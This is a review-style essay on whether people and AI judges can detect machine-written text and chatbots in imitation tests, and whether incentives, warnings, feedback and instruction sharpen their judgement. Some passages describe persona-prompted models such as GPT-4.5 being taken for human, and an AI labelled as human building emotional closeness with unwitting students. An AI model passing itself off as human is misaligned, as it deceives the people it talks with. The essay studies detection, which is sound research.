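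An AI researcher would probably find it hard to copy GPTZero's success. The program relies on statistical patterns in word choice, which a person can't calculate during a chat. It is also tuned specifically to language models. It was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, while Claude and GPT-5.5 were right every time. People may have some feeling for how predictable a reply is, as Rathi and colleagues suggest, but nobody has shown that they can use it reliably on messages of a few words.

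The automated judges had some advantages over the interrogators. They received complete transcripts and didn't have to think of questions or keep two conversations going. The best of them are also newer than the models they judged, so their training data may have included text by those models and the transcripts, which are public. Memorizing the transcripts is unlikely to explain Claude's score, though, because it should have helped just as much with witnesses that had a persona.

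Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6, which judged 77.6% of the pairs correctly without it and 77.9% with as much as the software allowed, a difference of two pairs. A smaller Claude model got worse with reasoning, falling from 63% to 58%. Claude's accuracy ranged from 59% to 86% across conversations of different lengths but did not rise steadily with length, and the interrogators stayed close to chance at most lengths. Hager and colleagues caution that there were few very long conversations and that the mix of machines varied with length.

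The choice of judge mattered much more. On the same 557 pairs, accuracy ranged from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 78% for Claude, with GPT-4 at 48%. All the judges read the same questions and answers, so the difference came entirely from how well they interpreted them. It is therefore plausible that some people could also learn much more from a lay interrogator's conversation than the interrogator did, at least when the machine has no persona.

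Experimenters could test whether AI researchers are skilled questioners by having researchers and lay judges question the same machine, then giving all the transcripts to new readers from both groups. If lay readers judged the researchers' transcripts more accurately than the lay judges' transcripts, the researchers must have asked more revealing questions. If researchers judged the same transcripts more accurately than lay readers did, they would be better at interpreting the answers.

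## Whether incentives, warnings and feedback sharpen judges

Experimenters might get better verdicts from ordinary judges by paying them for correct answers, warning them that a machine may be present, telling them after each verdict whether they were right, or teaching them what to look for. Most imitation tests include only the warning.

Payment gives judges a reason to read more carefully and, in a live chat, to think harder about their questions. A warning gives them a reason to look for a machine at all. Judges don't learn how machines write from either, but feedback lets them find out which of their ideas about machines are wrong, and instruction gives them better ideas from the start.

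### Effort without the right cues

The square-root rule used earlier for conversation length shows why trying harder may not be enough. Suppose that a judge who makes an effort takes in twice as much evidence of the same kind:

| Accuracy before | Accuracy with twice the evidence |
|---|---|
| 70% | 77% |
| 55% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 27% | 19% |

The last row starts from the interrogators' accuracy against GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt, and it falls because the extra evidence is misleading too.

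Misleading cues are common. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, readers of online profiles were suspicious of long words and unusual word pairs, although both appeared more often in the human profiles. They also trusted contractions such as "I'm", which appeared more often in the machine-written profiles. Readers who spent longer on a profile were no more accurate.

Effort may matter more in a live chat, where an interrogator who tries harder may think of a question that elicits a different kind of evidence. So payment might help interrogators even if it doesn't help readers.

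### Money for correct answers

Several researchers have rewarded readers for accuracy. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, showed people pairs of poems and asked which one a human had written. Jakesch and colleagues offered a bonus to half the people who judged the dating profiles in their study. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, gave students extra course credit for finding the sentence where a machine took over from a human author.

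| Experiment | Reward | Who could earn it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and Mossink, first study | €0.50 if one randomly chosen answer out of ten was right | Everyone | 50% accuracy |
| Köbis and Mossink, second study | The same | Everyone | 54% or 66% accuracy, depending on how the researchers chose the machine's poems |
| Jakesch and colleagues | $3 for at least 9 correct answers out of 12 | Half of 1,000 participants | 51.6% accuracy, no better than without the bonus |
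| Dugan and colleagues | Up to two points of course credit, depending on score | One of two course sections | Scores rose over time only in the section with the reward |

Köbis and Mossink conclude that recognising machine poetry is a matter of ability, not effort. Their experiments can't show this, because they had no comparison group without a reward for accuracy. The reward was also small. A reader who went from guessing to perfect accuracy would have gained 25 cents on average, less than two minutes' pay at the studies' hourly rates.

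Their second study shows how much accuracy depends on the machine's text when the reward stays the same. The human poems were by professionals such as Maya Angelou, and the machine poems were by GPT-2. Readers were right 54% of the time, not clearly better than guessing, when the researchers picked the best of GPT-2's attempts, and 66% of the time when the attempts were chosen at random. Newer machine poems can be just as hard to spot. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates averaged 51%.

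Jakesch and colleagues' experiment is a better test of whether money helps judges, because people with and without the bonus came from the same pool and judged the same set of profiles. The bonus was an experimental treatment, which implies the researchers assigned it at random. It was more than twice the basic fee of $1.40. Their estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of about two, so the bonus can't have helped much.

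The $3 bonus was all or nothing, which was a weakness. Someone who guessed had a 7% chance of getting nine out of 12 right. Someone who used the rule based on nonsense and repetition, which was right 59% of the time, would have had only about a 20% chance. Switching from guessing to that rule would therefore have raised a reader's expected earnings by about 40 cents. Paying for each correct answer might have been a stronger incentive, although readers would still have had to work out which cues to use.

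The students in Dugan and colleagues' study improved, but the reason is unclear. They saw a passage one sentence at a time and had to stop when they thought a machine had taken over the writing. They earned five points for stopping at the right sentence and one point less for each sentence they were late. One section of an artificial intelligence course got a flat two points of extra credit for playing for half an hour. The other got credit according to its total score and also received a detailed guide to spotting machine text.

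Scores rose with practice in the second section (a correlation of 0.42) but not in the first (−0.06). The researchers hadn't assigned individual students to the two conditions, and either the reward or the guide could have caused the improvement. Extra practice could have too, since students in the second section played an average of 148 rounds, compared with 46 in the first. The later averages may also have come mostly from keen players who kept going after others had stopped.

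The reward also encouraged students to play many rounds, because credit depended on total points. A student who guessed at random would have earned full credit after about 380 rounds. Some students found they could collect points without effort by always choosing the last sentence. Dugan and colleagues removed long runs of identical answers, which affected 61 of their 241 players.

The students averaged 2.13 points per round with the reward and guide and 1.97 without them, a small difference. Guessing would have earned 1.31. Unlike the readers of profiles, players who took longer over a round scored more. GPT-2, which wrote most of the passages, made mistakes that a careful reader could catch, such as a recipe that lists cracking the eggs after whisking them. Extra care is more useful when the text contains such errors.

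Köbis and Mossink searched earlier research and found no Turing test that had paid judges for accuracy. Some later live tests have offered rewards, but their designs don't isolate the effect of the rewards. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* changed several other conditions along with the bonus, and the Personal Imitation Game offered prizes but did not vary them. Jones and Bergen's interrogators earned nothing extra for being right.

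Experimenters could test the effect of incentives cleanly by offering a random half of the interrogators a substantial bonus for each correct verdict and having both halves judge the same machine. They would need nearly 400 verdicts from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%.

### Being told that a machine may be present

A warning may make much more difference than money, though the best evidence comes from a very small experiment. Ramos's review includes a 2026 study by Kober and colleagues, in which 21 women chatted by text with an AI or a human experimenter. Their accuracy was 85% when they knew in advance that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% when they didn't.

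That gap is unlikely to be due to chance if each figure came from 21 people, but chance is harder to rule out if the 21 were split between the two conditions. By Ramos's method, which counts each person as one observation, the true accuracy could be about 64% to 95% with a warning and 32% to 71% without one. All the participants were women, so the result may not apply to everyone.

It makes sense that a warning would improve accuracy, because people who expect a chatbot can ask testing questions and watch for odd replies. Those who don't must judge from memory, after a conversation in which they had no reason to look for clues. A warning could also make people readier to answer "machine", but that alone would not raise accuracy if participants met humans and machines equally often, because they would mistake one more human for a machine for each extra machine they caught.

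A warning alone does not ensure that judges detect a model. The interrogators at UC San Diego were all warned, and most still judged GPT-4.5, when given a persona, to be the human.

Even so, as Jones and Bergen suggested, imitation tests probably overstate how often people detect machines in daily life. Outside a test, detection depends both on whether people become suspicious and on how well they then judge. Suppose that one person in five becomes suspicious of a chatbot, and that 85% of those people identify it correctly. Only 17% of people would then detect it, compared with 85% in a test where everyone was warned.

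Participants in a test also have no other task and can be as rude or strange as they like. Someone chatting with a possible date or a customer service agent usually wants something from the conversation, and may be unwilling to risk offending a real person by sending nonsense.

Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than humans did in emotional conversations, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. According to PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, 322 students in the first study took turns with a partner to answer increasingly personal questions. All of them expected a human, but half were chatting with an AI. People who are focused on getting to know a partner may be poorly placed to notice that it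 is an AI.

Researchers have to mislead participants to study how warnings affect detection. In *A truly human interface*, experimenters told 41 adults that the study was about how strangers talk to each other, and didn't mention chatbots. Each participant then had a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot that predated large language models, and either read its replies on a screen or heard a woman speak them. Repeating the text version with a current model, and warning a random half of the participants, would give a much better estimate of the warning's effect than 21 people can.

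Permanent suspicion would lead people to accuse many humans of being machines. If five of every 100 strangers online were machines, and a warned person judged both humans and machines correctly 85% of the time, that person would catch about four of the five machines but also accuse about 14 real people. More than three quarters of the accusations would be false. In a test where half of the witnesses are machines, the same accuracy would make only 15% of accusations false.

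Some people become suspicious without being warned. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which readers accuse books about AI of being machine-written. Readers familiar with AI may have recognised its style, but others may have mistaken a bad human-written book for AI output. The paper leaves open which was more common.

### Feedback after each verdict

Feedback can help misled judges because it shows them that a cue they trust is wrong. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested this with 254 native speakers of Czech. Each participant saw 17 pairs of roughly 100-word passages. One passage in each pair was the real continuation of an existing text and the other was GPT-4o's. Participants said which was easier to read and which was human, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

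A random half of the judges learned after each pair which passage the machine had written, but not how they could have recognized it. They were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who learned their results only at the end. Accuracy rose during the experiment in the feedback group but not in the other group. At the estimated rate, a judge with feedback who began at 53% would reach about 75% by the twentieth and last pair, counting three attention checks.

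Part of the gain came from relying less on a bad cue. Without feedback, participants tended to assume that the more readable passage was human. Their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times as high when they found the human passage easier to read, compared with about three times as high for participants who received feedback. A few participants without feedback, but none with it, were almost always wrong, which the researchers attribute to a mistaken strategy.

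Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 and 4.3 out of 7. But without feedback, the more confident participants were, the less accurate they were, and at the highest level of confidence they were right less than half the time. This is a stronger mismatch than in Akpinar and colleagues' study, where the machine-learning readers were confident but unreliable.

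Feedback stopped people from being most certain when they were most wrong. Milička and colleagues describe the feedback group's confidence as justified, which is a little generous, because that group's confident answers tended to be more accurate but the trend was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups is much clearer.

People can also judge their own performance fairly well without feedback on each answer. In Köbis and Mossink's first study, readers rated their confidence at 62 out of 100 before seeing any poems, then got 50% right. In the second, readers estimated after the task that they had answered an average of 6.0 out of ten correctly, and the true average was 5.9. A reward for an accurate estimate may have made them more careful, but having already seen the poems may also have helped.

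Feedback doesn't always improve accuracy. Jakesch and colleagues had 1,000 people judge professional profiles and told half of them whether each answer was right. Accuracy with feedback was 51.2%, no better than without it. The participants saw only 12 profiles, one at a time, from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on more than 37,000 real ones.

Twelve answers may be too few to learn from when cues are that weak. A cue that is right 59% of the time would be right for at least seven of 12 profiles in 63% of cases, but one that is right only half the time would do as well in 39%. A participant could easily drop the useful cue after some bad luck and keep the useless one.

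The Czech passages were probably easier to learn from. Participants could compare both passages side by side with the correct labels. The researchers also set GPT-4o to always choose its most probable next word, which can make a model repeat itself. In the example they print, a mushroom expert says he loves mushrooms, loves their smell, shape and colours, and continues this way for several more sentences.

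In Dugan and colleagues' study, both sections of students saw the correct answer after every round, but only the section with a guide and a score-based reward improved. Judges may need a reason to study feedback before it helps them.

Frequent users of language models may have learned in a similar way to the Czech participants. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows who wrote it, so every draft is a labelled example. A year of editing could provide thousands of examples, far more than any of these experiments did. But use alone may not be enough, because Milička and colleagues found no relation between how often participants used AI and how accurate they were, with or without feedback.

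In a live test, feedback should help most against a machine that judges take for human more often than they do real people, because a few corrections might teach them to reverse how they interpret a cue such as slang. But they might learn only to recognise that one character. Milička and colleagues' participants also practised on a single model in a single session, so their improvement may not last or carry over to other models. Judges may also get tired, as Loth and colleagues' doubtful figures for news readers suggest, so more practice won't necessarily help.

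### Instruction in what to look for

Instruction could teach judges good cues that they would otherwise have to discover themselves, but its measured effects are mostly small. Brief training by Clark and colleagues raised crowdworkers' accuracy on GPT-3's texts only to about 55%. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* mentions teachers of English as a second language who improved from 61% to 67% after brief exposure to machine essays and some practice on their own.

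Dugan and colleagues' guide listed typical machine errors, with marked examples and common pitfalls. Whether a student had read the guide predicted their score better than any other answer in the exit survey, but the relationship was very weak. Diligent students may also have been more likely both to read the guide and to play carefully.

Advice of this kind also goes out of date. In the students' game, the most reliable reasons for suspecting a machine were breaches of common sense, irrelevant sentences and contradictions. These were good clues to GPT-2, but current models seldom make mistakes such as telling a cook to crack eggs that are already whisked. Bad grammar was the least reliable reason even with GPT-2.

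Advice to ignore slang would at best bring misled live judges back to about 50% accuracy. Telling them that slang is a sign of a machine could do more against GPT-4.5's persona, but it would fail against a machine with a more formal persona and would lead judges to accuse real people who use slang.
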